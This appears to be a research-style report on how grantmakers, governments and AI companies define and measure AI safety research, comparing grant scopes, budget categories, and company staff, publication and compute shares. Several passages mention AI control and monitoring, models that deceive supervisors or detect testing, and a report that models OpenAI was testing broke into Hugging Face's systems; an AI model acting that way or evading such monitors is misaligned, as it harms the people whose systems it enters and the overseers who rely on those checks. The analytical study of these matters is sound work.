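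The draft explains some of these exclusions, and none of the reasons given is that the work isn't safety research. Schmidt Sciences left out red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, because it considered this good and important engineering rather than basic science. It left out formal verification, mathematically proving that a system has some property, partly because a British government agency already planned to fund it. It left out ethics and policy because it intended to support them separately.

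Schmidt Sciences has since changed its scope, and in 2026 it offered grants of up to $5 million for technical research that helps people to "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems" (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* gives its first aim as characterising and forecasting misalignment, a concern much closer to Open Philanthropy's. Schmidt Sciences says in its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), that applicants need not match any listed question if they clearly advance the scientific objective behind it. Research that sets out to advocate a particular policy or law remains out of scope, according to the answers to applicants' questions in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026).

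The AI Safety Fund limits its support to research on the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners, and it has more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, one of its purposes is to make independent evaluations of these models' capabilities more standardised. The fund therefore counts measuring capabilities as safety work, provided the aim is to find out whether a model is dangerous. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants, including one to Morgan State University to compare how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

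The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call for proposals on AI agents, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, limited projects to one year and $500,000 and required them to focus on frontier models and their deployed versions. It also stated that the fund was independent of its backers and promised that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at the time. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the four companies, took over. Applicants no longer have the safeguard of an outside administrator, though this does not show that the companies now influence the choice of grants.

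In a 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation excluded work on the alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight of individual AI agents, which other funders regard as central, because it wanted research on what happens when many agents interact. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind among the partners. They are funding one part of the field, and neither would say that interpretability is irrelevant to safety.

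The lie detector would get a different answer from each of these funders:

| Funder and call | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Yes | Probes that detect falsehoods are among the projects it prefers |
| Future of Life Institute | Depends | The team must show that the results bear on existential catastrophe |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2024 draft | Probably not | The probe is a new method for improving safety |
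| AI Safety Fund, 2024 call on agents | Only if redesigned | The team would have to work on agents that use frontier models |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | No | The probe oversees a single model |

### Scope, quality and category

Each answer in the table concerns scope, meaning whether the project is the kind of work the funder wants to support. Whether the project is good and which category the funder later records the grant under are separate decisions. Funders often merge the three, and people who count grants then draw conclusions about one from evidence about another.

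The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, judges a proposal's scope separately from its quality. Under its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), reviewers first check whether a proposal fits one of four focus areas and meets the basic requirements. Proposals that pass go to at least three technical advisers, and the applicants have a short interview. This procedure makes it possible to say why a proposal failed, but the programme's scope is still just as contestable. It covers technologies that connect to the brain, which few other definitions of AI safety would include. The institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) justifies including them as a way of strengthening human capabilities as advanced AI approaches.

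Some criteria help only in choosing among proposals already in scope. For Open Philanthropy's separate call on AI governance, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists six considerations: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. A theory of change explains how the work would lead to the intended result, so it overlaps with the threat-model test. The other five are not specific to AI safety and could apply equally to charities in other fields, such as malaria prevention.

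A rejection is poor evidence that a project isn't safety research. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals, and most of the others may have been in scope but weaker or too expensive. Legal problems can also lead a funder to reject a proposal. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) describes how grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to politics created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, the manager changed which grants to consider because of these risks.

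Grant records can also make AI safety funding look larger than it is. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million. Its remit was the long-term future in general, although it concentrated on AI in its last few years, so counting the whole sum as AI safety funding would include grants for other work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a narrower remit but still covers several kinds of work. It will mostly support technical safety and governance, plus activities such as recruiting people to the field, and it may make a few grants on whether AI systems could have feelings. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the managers plan to publish quarterly reports that break spending down by cause area, which would let readers subtract spending that doesn't fit their own definition of safety research.

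The same managers will leave some sensitive grants out of their public database and include them only in the aggregate reports. Lists of individual grants, such as Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants collected from public sources, may therefore omit grants that count as safety research by every definition.

### Judgement against checklists

The LTFF relied on part-time fund managers rather than a checklist. Their main work was research, policy or running organisations. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of them plan to continue, describes how such a process works. One grantmaker investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may then add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

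Suppose three grantmakers score the lie detector proposal 4, 3 and 1. The average is about 2.7, so the team gets funded if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 3. The grantmaker who gave it 1 may have thought that the team was inexperienced, that the method would mostly help companies build better products, or that catching false statements wasn't safety research. The score doesn't show which, although the written assessment might.

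The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate procedure, the S-Process, which has distributed over $100 million across several programmes. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away. If one funder is giving away $2 million and another $1 million, they pay $60,000 and $30,000 towards a $90,000 project they both want to support. The procedure combines the evaluators' judgements precisely, but it still depends on those judgements, and a project's rank doesn't show what anyone meant by safety.

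Rejected applicants have complained that this kind of grantmaking is informal and subjective. They argue that without written criteria and a score for each one, a funder can't tell whether its grants follow its principles or its staff's tastes. Grantmakers who used to be researchers may prefer research to political advocacy because they understand it better. Applicants who receive a polite refusal with no explanation don't learn what to change. These critics propose a scoring sheet like those many public bodies and charities use, which gives each criterion a fixed number of points. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they explained why.

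The funders' own statements partly support the complaint. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its evaluators' familiarity had shaped its list of areas. The LTFF manager wrote that the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and gave this as the main reason for closing the fund instead of handing its name to a new team. If that is right, LTFF grants from 2019 and 2025 may not have met the same standard, because the people judging them could have changed.

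The funders argue in their defence that good projects are hard to recognise from a list of features. The LTFF manager argues that people who do the work themselves are more likely to notice an important but unfashionable idea, and that full-time grantmakers rarely know an area deeply unless they spent years in it beforehand. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, which expects most investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. A scoring sheet that rewards a clear plan and a strong record would tend to mark down the long shots that such a fund exists to support. If the points were published, applicants would also know what to write. The stated-purpose test already has this weakness, and a detailed scoring sheet could extend it to other criteria.

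Neither side can settle the matter with results. A malaria charity can measure whether infections fall, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented, so grantmakers get little feedback for improving a checklist or their own instincts. Without that evidence, the case for relying on judgement is more convincing for assessing a proposal's quality than for deciding whether it counts as safety research. Recognising a brilliant but odd proposal may well take experience that can't be written into a form. Writing down which harm the proposal addresses, and which definition of safety it meets, takes a few sentences and would not stop anyone from funding it. In its guide, Open Philanthropy already did much of this for technical research, though it didn't explain how evaluators would weigh one strength against another.

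Donors who can't judge grants can try to judge the grantmakers. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluates funds before recommending them. It decided that its assessment of the LTFF could not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that the charity approached eight candidates that work on global catastrophic risks in 2026. Only one, which funds work on nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to assess.

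## How government programmes draw the boundary

Government programmes that fund safety research also leave out work that other programmes treat as central to it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, has run several grant programmes, two of them with nearly opposite scopes. One, opened in 2024 when the body was still called the AI Safety Institute, paid for research on the systems around AI, such as hospitals, banks and the news media. The other, opened in 2025, paid mainly for research on the models themselves.

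The AI Security Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) distinguishes systemic safety from model safety. Systemic safety means protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of using AI, while model safety means making the models safer, for example by testing them for harmful abilities. The institute gave applicants the example of AI-generated misinformation. A project to fine-tune or further train a model to make fewer false statements was out of scope, but a project seeking ways to help people trust genuine content even when much of what AI produces is unreliable was in scope.

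AISI separated the two teams by where they intervene. A threat-model test would not separate them, because both are worried about the same harm. Making one chatbot more truthful does nothing about a forger who uses a different one, but a newspaper that can prove its photographs are genuine helps its readers whichever model the forger used. AISI did not suggest that the first team's work wasn't safety research, and said it wanted to invest in both kinds. It later encouraged unsuccessful applicants to try the programme for research on models.

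The topics were broad. AISI's examples included insurance against AI risks, worker retraining, school assessment and emergency services' use of AI. It wanted projects that studied society's vulnerability to advanced AI over the next two to five years, gathered data on the problem, or tested ways to make society more resilient. It was less interested in capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. Some of these projects, such as those on AI tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, would probably not appear in ETO's count of safety papers, because they apply AI to another field's safety problem.

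Outside reviewers assessed the applications first. AISI expected so many that it warned it might choose the shortlist partly at random. An expert panel then made recommendations, and AISI took the final decisions, selecting 20 projects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*, puts the total funding at about £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

### The Alignment Project

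AISI opened the Alignment Project, its programme for research on models, in July 2025. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project is in scope if it addresses either control or alignment. Control means preventing AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even if they try to, and alignment means designing systems that don't try.

The team with the more truthful chatbot would not automatically qualify here either. It would have to connect false statements to one of the two questions, perhaps by studying models that knowingly mislead their supervisors. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* invites work close to this. It asks for better reward models, which stand in for human raters in preference learning, because a model trained against a flawed reward model can learn to deceive its supervisors without anyone noticing. This work is research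 on models, so it would not have qualified for the systemic programme.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) rules on several borderline subjects. AISI accepted research on new threats as well as defences, work on models that process images, and governance and policy studies that fitted the programme's priorities. When applicants asked about data privacy and about software and hardware security, AISI gave the same answer to both: "If linked to AI safety and security risks, then yes." The answer is nearly circular, since it makes a topic count as safety if it is linked to safety. AISI excluded certain costs, such as lobbying and staff training, but no topics by name.

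The two programmes had almost the same selection criteria. AISI wanted systemic proposals to be innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists the same four qualities and adds a fifth, a team and budget likely to deliver. Applicants had to satisfy all five. The main difference in procedure was that AISI's own researchers reviewed the initial applications and spent several weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their proposals before a separate panel judged them. The programme's other funders could also score applications by their own criteria, so a project that met AISI's standard might not have appealed to a particular company or charity.

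In its announcement to alignment researchers, AISI said it had deliberately chosen research areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates", so it didn't intend the list to describe the whole field. This is an additionality test applied to topics rather than to individual projects. For the Challenge Fund, a separate programme that opened in March 2025, AISI asked each applicant to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to AISI's *Grants*.

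The Alignment Project began with £15 million and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and agencies of several other governments among the backers, so the £27 million is not a measure of British public spending. The programme also offered computing credits, and investment in companies in exchange for equity. It is now closed, and AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

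### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, asked for stronger evidence of safety than AISI did. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for systems that contain machine learning and are safe "with high levels of confidence". Its examples came from medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, though NSF also accepted work on general-purpose models.

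Suppose a team applied to NSF for a grant to make a self-driving car safe in snow. It would first have to identify the parts of the car that learn from data and explain why they suited the task. Then it would have to state, in plain English, what it meant by safety for the whole car, and why that mattered. It might promise that the car would stop in time for all but one in a million pedestrians. It would have to specify the conditions under which the promise held, such as at least 50 metres of visibility, and provide a method for checking how well the car met it. Finally, it would have to validate the method through simulations, prototypes and tests on real systems, which could be small-scale. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of the required sections. It also returned proposals for the larger grants, of $800,001 to $1.5 million, if they did not include plans for experiments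 on an actual system.

NSF excluded four kinds of work:

- applications of existing machine-learning methods that ignored safety characteristics such as robustness and uncertainty
- research on learning systems that did not also focus on their safety
- projects that made a system safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks
- research on securing systems against adversaries

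The third exclusion resembles the net-effect test but is weaker. A project that made a car both safer and faster could still qualify, as long as the safety did not come mainly from the better performance. The fourth exclusion, which covers malicious inputs, would surprise many researchers, because many lists of safety topics include resistance to them. NSF counted robustness as a kind of safety, so a team could study a camera that fails in fog, but not one that fails because someone has put a misleading sticker on a road sign.

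NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and its close partner foundation, Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million over the 2023 and 2024 financial years on about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and recorded it under its own work on risks from advanced AI. NSF then awarded the money to researchers, so anyone who adds Open Philanthropy's grants to NSF's awards may count that money twice.

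In one announcement, NSF reported awards worth $10.9 million. It has since archived the call, which had its last deadline in January 2024. But the larger projects could run for up to four years, so some of the research may continue until 2028.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities, not a grant programme, though its contributors hope it will influence funders and governments. Singapore's government convened researchers, companies and officials in April 2025 to begin the work, and again in May 2026 to update it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and Oskar Galeev was also a lead writer. It covers only technical research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for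 work that does both. The list excludes policy research and systems built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars.

The 2026 edition sorts research into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares society for failures and misuse, for example by reporting incidents, fixing software flaws faster and finding ways to identify AI agents.

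The 2025 edition had only the first three areas. Casper and Mindermann say they elevated societal resilience to an area of its own because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also prioritised recent problems, including misuse for cyberattacks and sexual imagery, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and models that can tell when someone is testing them. A new companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents.

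The new area overlaps heavily with AISI's systemic grants, since both include infrastructure for AI agents and the screening of DNA orders. A researcher who had worked on these subjects for years would find more of her work under its own heading in 2026, even though the work had not changed.

The four sets of rules would treat the same projects quite differently. The projects below are invented, and some answers depend on how reviewers would read the rules.

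| Project | AISI systemic grants | Alignment Project | NSF programme | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements | No | Only with a link to control or alignment | No, if the gain is mainly ordinary accuracy | Probably |
| Proving that news photographs are genuine | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, as societal resilience |
| Making self-driving cars safe in snow | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
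| Protecting AI agents from hidden malicious instructions | Only at the level of wider systems | Yes, with a link to safety and security risks | No | Yes |

None of the projects is in scope for every programme, so any figure for "government-funded safety research" depends on which programmes it includes and how much each one spends.

### Safety in the US research budget

The US government publishes totals for AI research spending but does not report safety separately. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks, divides spending into 12 subject areas. One is artificial intelligence, whose definition for the 2026 budget includes "ensuring safety and security" along with basic AI methods, training data, standards and several other subjects. Agencies report a total for the whole area, so readers can't tell how much went to safety.

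Each agency places a project in the area that describes it most specifically, so work that could be safety research by some definition is split among several areas. Research on how someone might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals goes under artificial intelligence. A study of AI that helps to detect hackers goes under cybersecurity. Work on a robot arm that stops when a person comes near would go under robotics, which is defined to include "safe human-robot interaction", even if the robot uses machine vision.

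NITRD has an artificial intelligence area, and it reports AI work in its 11 other areas separately as "AI Crosscut" so that this work isn't missed. The 2025 request for non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion, with $1.95 billion in the artificial intelligence area and $1.36 billion, or 41 percent, in the others. To get a figure for safety, an analyst would have to classify individual awards in all 12 areas.

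The government changed the wording of these definitions without waiting for a new budget. In May 2026 the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body, published its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* on the 2026 budget request, which included $2.8 billion for AI research. The supplement's definition of AI research refers to "AI security and resilience" instead of "safety and security", and no longer mentions ethical, legal and societal implications. NSTC also removed "trustworthiness" from the definition of cybersecurity research, and "trust" and "transparency" from one of the areas on powerful computers. Two years earlier, ExecutiveGov reported, the government had titled a progress report on its AI research "Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence R&D".

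Agencies used the earlier definitions to compile their figures for the same budget. A project could therefore have been counted first as safety and then as security, without any change to its researchers, funding or experiments. Under the new heading, NSTC includes research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, which many safety researchers would recognise as their own subject. A search for the word "safety" in the new definition would miss this research.

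### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes can move a grant between categories in any database that sorts grants by the funder's name. The 20 systemic teams, for example, applied to a safety institute in 2024 and carried out their projects for a security institute. The backers of the Alignment Project include the British security institute and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, so the same project could count as safety in one country's records and security in another's. In American records, evaluations of dangerous capabilities could move from "safety" to "standards", although the tests stayed the same.

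A new name can also come with a real change of scope. When the British government announced the renaming, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2024, AISI had explicitly invited work on bias, and its examples of systemic projects included biases in transport systems and in the allocation of emergency services. A year later, researchers on those subjects had good reason to expect less interest from the institute.

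The British documents don't support some critics' inference that the two governments were giving up on safety. AISI launched the Alignment Project, its largest investment in the subject, five months after the renaming, and it still describes its grants as supporting work on both "security and safety". The government's own statement does support the narrower claim that the institute moved away from bias.

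The American evidence is harder to interpret. The Commerce Department said its renamed centre would evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which were already part of safety testing. The new budget definitions show that officials preferred different words, but not that any agency cancelled or redirected a project. NSF's archived programme is not good evidence of a retreat, because NSF had only planned to fund it in 2023 and 2024, and the final deadline passed a year before the change of administration.

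Grant descriptions from before and after a name change would be better evidence, because they state what researchers set out to do. AISI publishes some of this information and acknowledges that it has adjusted its research programme in response to government priorities as well as changes in AI. But it says it can't publish all its methods and research objectives because some of the work is sensitive, so outsiders can check its grants more easily than its in-house research.

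## How AI companies assign staff, papers and compute to safety

Much safety research takes place inside AI companies, where outsiders have no call for proposals or list of grants to read. They rely on what a company discloses, usually the size of its safety teams, its publications or the share of its compute used for safety. A staff list leaves out safety work by other teams. A list of publications leaves out most of the work that makes frontier models more capable, because companies keep it secret. A compute figure depends on how the company classifies training runs that make a model both safer and more capable.

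### Staff

A company that counts the members of its safety teams is applying the organisational-home test. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and engineers, and 80 of them, or 8 percent, are on the safety team. Another 200 people work on products and security but spend a fifth of their time on safety, for example by training the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. That adds the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. The safety team spends a quarter of its time making the chatbot more useful, which subtracts 20. Safety work therefore takes the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, or 10 percent of working time.

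Companies sometimes report a team's growth instead of its size. In an August 2024 summary of its work, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team said it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by another 37 percent so far that year. That made the team about 1.9 times as large, but growth rates don't show what share of the company's researchers it employed. A count of the team would also leave out two other groups in the same wider safety organisation, one that did safety training for the then-current Gemini models and one that worked on models that respect a range of values and viewpoints.

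Staff numbers also become a less accurate measure of effort as AI systems take over more of the work, because a safety researcher who supervises 50 AI agents still counts as one person. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Work counts as led by Claude when the model does most of a task from a broad instruction and people only supervise.

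### Publications

In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke checked whether AI companies' publications matched their reputations. People Finke knew generally thought that Anthropic devoted the most resources to making AI go well, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 Google DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023.

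Finke had one of Google's language models estimate the probability that each title was about "safety", "capabilities" or "other", with the three probabilities adding up to one. A title counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to show how the probability that a publication was about safety changed over time.

Anthropic's safety share fell markedly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

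The samples are too small to rank the companies with much confidence. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could move a year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledged that the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

Rounding adds another error. If ten papers each had a 40 percent chance of being about safety, about four of them probably would be, but the study would count none. Dual-benefit work is especially likely to be missed. A title about preference learning might get 45 percent for safety, 45 percent for capabilities and 10 percent for other, and so not count as safety. Adding up the probabilities instead of rounding them would avoid this, though the probabilities would still be based on titles.

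Readers raised two more serious objections. One was that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed. Suppose that 30 of the 86 posts in the study, or 35 percent, were about safety, and that the alignment blog had 40 more. The true share would be 70 out of 126, or 56 percent. The omission could also produce a false decline over time, if Anthropic was publishing just as much safety research but putting a growing share of it on the separate blog. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version.

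Another reader objected that AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected the successful results to come out after about six months, but the reader thought even that was too optimistic. This secrecy makes a company look more devoted to safety than it is. If a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 10 percent of its research but 40 percent of its publications.

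The same reader noted that Google DeepMind does far more scientific research than the other two and can publish it freely. Its safety share therefore looks lower than it would if the study had covered only work on language models. But dropping the science papers would still leave out the secret work on language models, which is the main problem.

Finke suggested using research papers instead of blog posts and giving more weight to papers with more authors. That would be fairer to a company that publishes a few large projects, but it would still miss unpublished projects. The study is a reasonable record of what three companies chose to put on their websites, but it can't show what share of their research was about safety.

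### Anthropic's measurement of compute

Compute figures can include secret work that a list of papers leaves out. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". However, a safety share depends on both how long the chips ran and what the work was for, and the purpose is harder to verify.

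According to IT之家, Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse.

Anthropic called the estimate conservative for these reasons, which is true if dual-benefit work counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would put all such work under capabilities, so by their rule Anthropic was correct to leave it out. The estimate could also be too high. If a project that Anthropic classed as pure safety research turned out to improve its models as well, the true figure under Dean and Larsen's rule would be lower than 6 percent.

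Anthropic's warning that compute understates safety work matters more for judging how hard a company is working on safety than for slowing AI progress by restricting compute. For slowing progress, it makes sense to treat work that uses very little compute as negligible, as Westover and Sheffield do in their proposed definition of capabilities activities.

The measurement covers only the week of July 13 to 20, and safety's share of compute can change as large training runs start and stop, even if safety researchers do the same amount of work. If safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 in one week, and the company starts a training run that uses another 50 the next, safety's share falls to 4 percent. If the company instead pauses training that was using 40 units, the share rises to 10 percent. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

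To check a company's figure, an outsider would need to know what each computing job was for. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record every research job's owner, code, data, chip type and chip hours, along with any AI agent that started it. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories. Because different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, the company would also have to convert the hours to a common unit, such as hours on one standard model of chip.

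Anthropic acknowledges that its measures are prototypes and that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. They would monitor the compute figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. But evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, although they could share their main conclusions about risk.

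### Two readings of 12 percent

Press reports about the measurement also give a second figure, 12 percent, but differ on what it represents. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research.

Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of research compute that week, 6 of them for safety. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 12 units, and anywhere from none to half of that could have gone to safety. If IT之家 is right, safety accounted for 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven research, about twice its share of research compute overall. AI-driven research could then have used at most 50 units, since 12 percent of 50 is 6. If it used 30, 3.6 of those would have gone to safety, leaving 2.4 safety units among the other 70, or about 3 percent of them.

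Both readings are arithmetically possible. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This fits EconoTimes' reading, since a company considering such a limit would want to know how much compute the agents were already using, but it doesn't prove it. The finding that Claude led 26 percent of research doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from a different month and measures tasks instead of compute.

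The 12 percent could support the argument that AI agents were working on safety more than the rest of the company was if IT之家's reading is correct, but not if EconoTimes' is. A writer who needs a safety share should use the 6 percent, and should quote the 12 percent only alongside Anthropic's definition.

### Training runs with two purposes

Anthropic's exclusion of dual-benefit work could greatly affect its figure, because companies train a model for many purposes at once. A single run of reinforcement learning might reward the model for writing correct code, solving mathematics problems, admitting ignorance and refusing to help with a cyberattack. Training on these tasks changes the same model and uses the same chips.

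Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute. It spends 5 on experiments that are purely about safety, 40 on its main training run and 55 on other capabilities research. In the training run, a tenth of the compute goes to examples meant to make the model safer. The company could divide up the run in several ways:

| Rule for the shared run | Safety compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Count the whole run as capabilities | 5 | 5% |
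| Divide the run according to the purpose of the examples | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9% |
| Count the whole run as safety because it has a safety purpose | 5 + 40 = 45 | 45% |

The third rule is too generous, but a company could use it and truthfully say that 45 percent of its research compute went to projects with a safety purpose. Dividing the run's compute according to the purpose of each training example seems like a fair compromise, but someone has to decide what each example is for. An example that teaches a model to admit a mistake in its code could count as safety or non-safety.

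A company might instead count only the extra compute that safety requires, by estimating how much the training run would have used without the safety examples and subtracting that from what it did use. This comes closest to measuring what the company gives up, but nobody can observe the run that didn't happen. If the company would have replaced the safety examples with more mathematics problems, the run would have been just as large and the extra compute would be zero.

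Counting the whole run as capabilities is the safest rule for monitoring a slowdown, because a company can't then pass off the training of a powerful new model as safety work by including a few examples of good behaviour. The second rule is more useful to readers who want to know how much effort goes into making products safe. A company could serve both purposes by reporting shared runs as a separate category and briefly explaining what they were for.

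### OpenAI's two figures of 20 percent

OpenAI has given two figures of 20 percent that are easy to confuse with each other or compare with Anthropic's 6 percent. In July 2023 it promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way to align AI systems much more intelligent than people.

The words "secured to date" fixed the size of the pledge. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it had to give the team 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would still have met the pledge, though they would be only 2 percent of the total. The pledge also set no schedule, so OpenAI could have provided 5 units a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year.

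By most accounts the team got much less compute than it had expected. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had never met the commitment and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. His sources were about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, but Leike had said publicly when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever left at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

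Since the four years were not over, OpenAI could still have provided the compute later, but it had promised the compute to a team that no longer existed. OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research, so anyone checking the pledge would have had to decide which projects elsewhere in the company counted towards it. A record of the compute each project used, kept from the start, would have made this much easier.

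In August 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring its riskiest work, after models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

The overhead is a fifth of the compute used by the monitored work, so it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work uses 30 units out of a company's 100, monitoring adds 6, or 5.7 percent of the new total of 106. Even if the system covered everything the company did, monitoring would use 20 units out of 120, or about 17 percent.

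| Company and date | What the figure counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 (20%) | Compute promised for aligning superintelligent AI | Compute secured by that date |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (about 6%) | Safety research, without dual-benefit work | Research compute in one week |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (about 20%) | Extra compute for monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work |

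These numbers give no reason to think that OpenAI spends three times as much of its compute on safety research as Anthropic does.

### Whether running a safeguard is research

Monitoring can prevent harm, so any account of a company's safety work should include it, but preventing harm doesn't make it research. The Frascati Manual, which many governments use for research statistics, defines research and development as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge. A bank that runs a fraud filter on every payment is protecting its customers without doing research on fraud.

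Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents shows how routine much of this work is, since most of the compute in such a process goes to applying an existing method. According to IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they happen. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Around 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers.

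Some monitoring work is closer to research. Engineers might run two monitors on the same transcripts to see which catches more misbehaviour, or ask a model to try to get past a monitor so that they can fix the weakness. They would be trying to learn something new, and other companies could use the result. Routine use of the finished monitor would normally teach them nothing new. Some cases are borderline, because researchers may later study the transcripts from routine monitoring to find out how agents misbehave. It would then be reasonable to count the compute for the study as research, but not the compute for the original monitoring.

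Dean and Larsen also separate the two, putting monitors that check for misuse in their own category, outside research and development. Their example is an invented company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 4 percent on research with little effect on capabilities, and 4 percent on safeguard classifiers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. Research with little effect on capabilities therefore uses about 6 percent of all research compute (4/68). If the company relabelled its classifiers as safety research, that share would rise to 11 percent (8/72) without any new experiments.

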